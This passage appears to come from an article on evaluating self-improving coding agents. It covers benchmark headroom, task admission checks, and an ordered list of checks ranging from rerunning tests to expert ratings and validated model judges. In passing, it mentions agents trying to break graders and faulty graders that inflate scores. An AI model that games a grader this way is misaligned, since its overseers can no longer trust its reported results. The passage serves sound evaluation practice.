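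The headroom may be smaller than it looks, because the best possible score is theoretical. If flawed problems capped honest scores on that task at 80%, an agent scoring 74% would have closed 91% of the achievable gap. Dividing by the gap also magnifies noise when the baseline is high. With a baseline of 90%, a random one-point change counts as 10% of the gap.

Scale's admission checks for new tasks address some of these problems. Before accepting a task, Scale reruns each baseline to measure how much it varies and lets agents try to break the grader. A submission that changes nothing must be marked invalid. Two researchers then check, among other things, that the task separates weaker models from stronger ones.

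### An order for the checks

The studies support starting with the cheapest checks and asking people to rate work last.

1. Check that the test ran properly. A timeout or an outdated copy of the code produces a failure that says nothing about the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a study of 1,960 Java projects in which developers reran only 3.2% of automated builds, but about 68% of those changed their result. (Developers presumably reran the ones they already doubted.)
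2. Run the same version again. The monograph treats three runs as a workable minimum. A gain smaller than the difference between identical runs doesn't count for much.
3. Count the tasks on which versions differ. If there are only a few, add harder ones before concluding that the agent has stopped improving.
4. Test on held-out tasks, in a shuffled order, and with the learned material switched off. Include tasks that earlier versions solved, since Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how many of those the agent now fails.
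5. Spend the same budget on the original agent. On Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues gave the unchanged agent five attempts and let the model pick the best one without seeing any test results. It scored 72.3%. Harness evolution with the same budget and no test results scored 67.4%, slightly less than a single attempt with the original harness (68.2%).
6. Have experts rate fresh outputs, and compare their ranking with the score. If a judge guided the loop, Ren and colleagues advise using a different one for the final result and checking it against human reviews.

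The first five checks can't replace the sixth because none of them would expose a faulty grader. But the sixth takes a lot of expert time. If two experts each spend 20 minutes on each of 55 outputs, one check takes about 37 hours of their combined time. Checking after every round of a 50-round loop would take more than 1,800 hours, while checking four times over the whole run would take about 150.

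People can also rate a sample and leave the rest to a model judge that agrees with them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a study in which people labeled 115 of 1,902 disputed cases. Each model judge agreed with the human labels at 0.77 to 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and a vote of five models then decided all 1,902. This saves most of the work only while the judge stays accurate, so the monograph advises checking it again whenever the subject, the rubric or the model changes. In a self-improving loop the outputs also change, and each check needs new human ratings because ratings of an old version's work don't show whether the judge can still assess the new version's.
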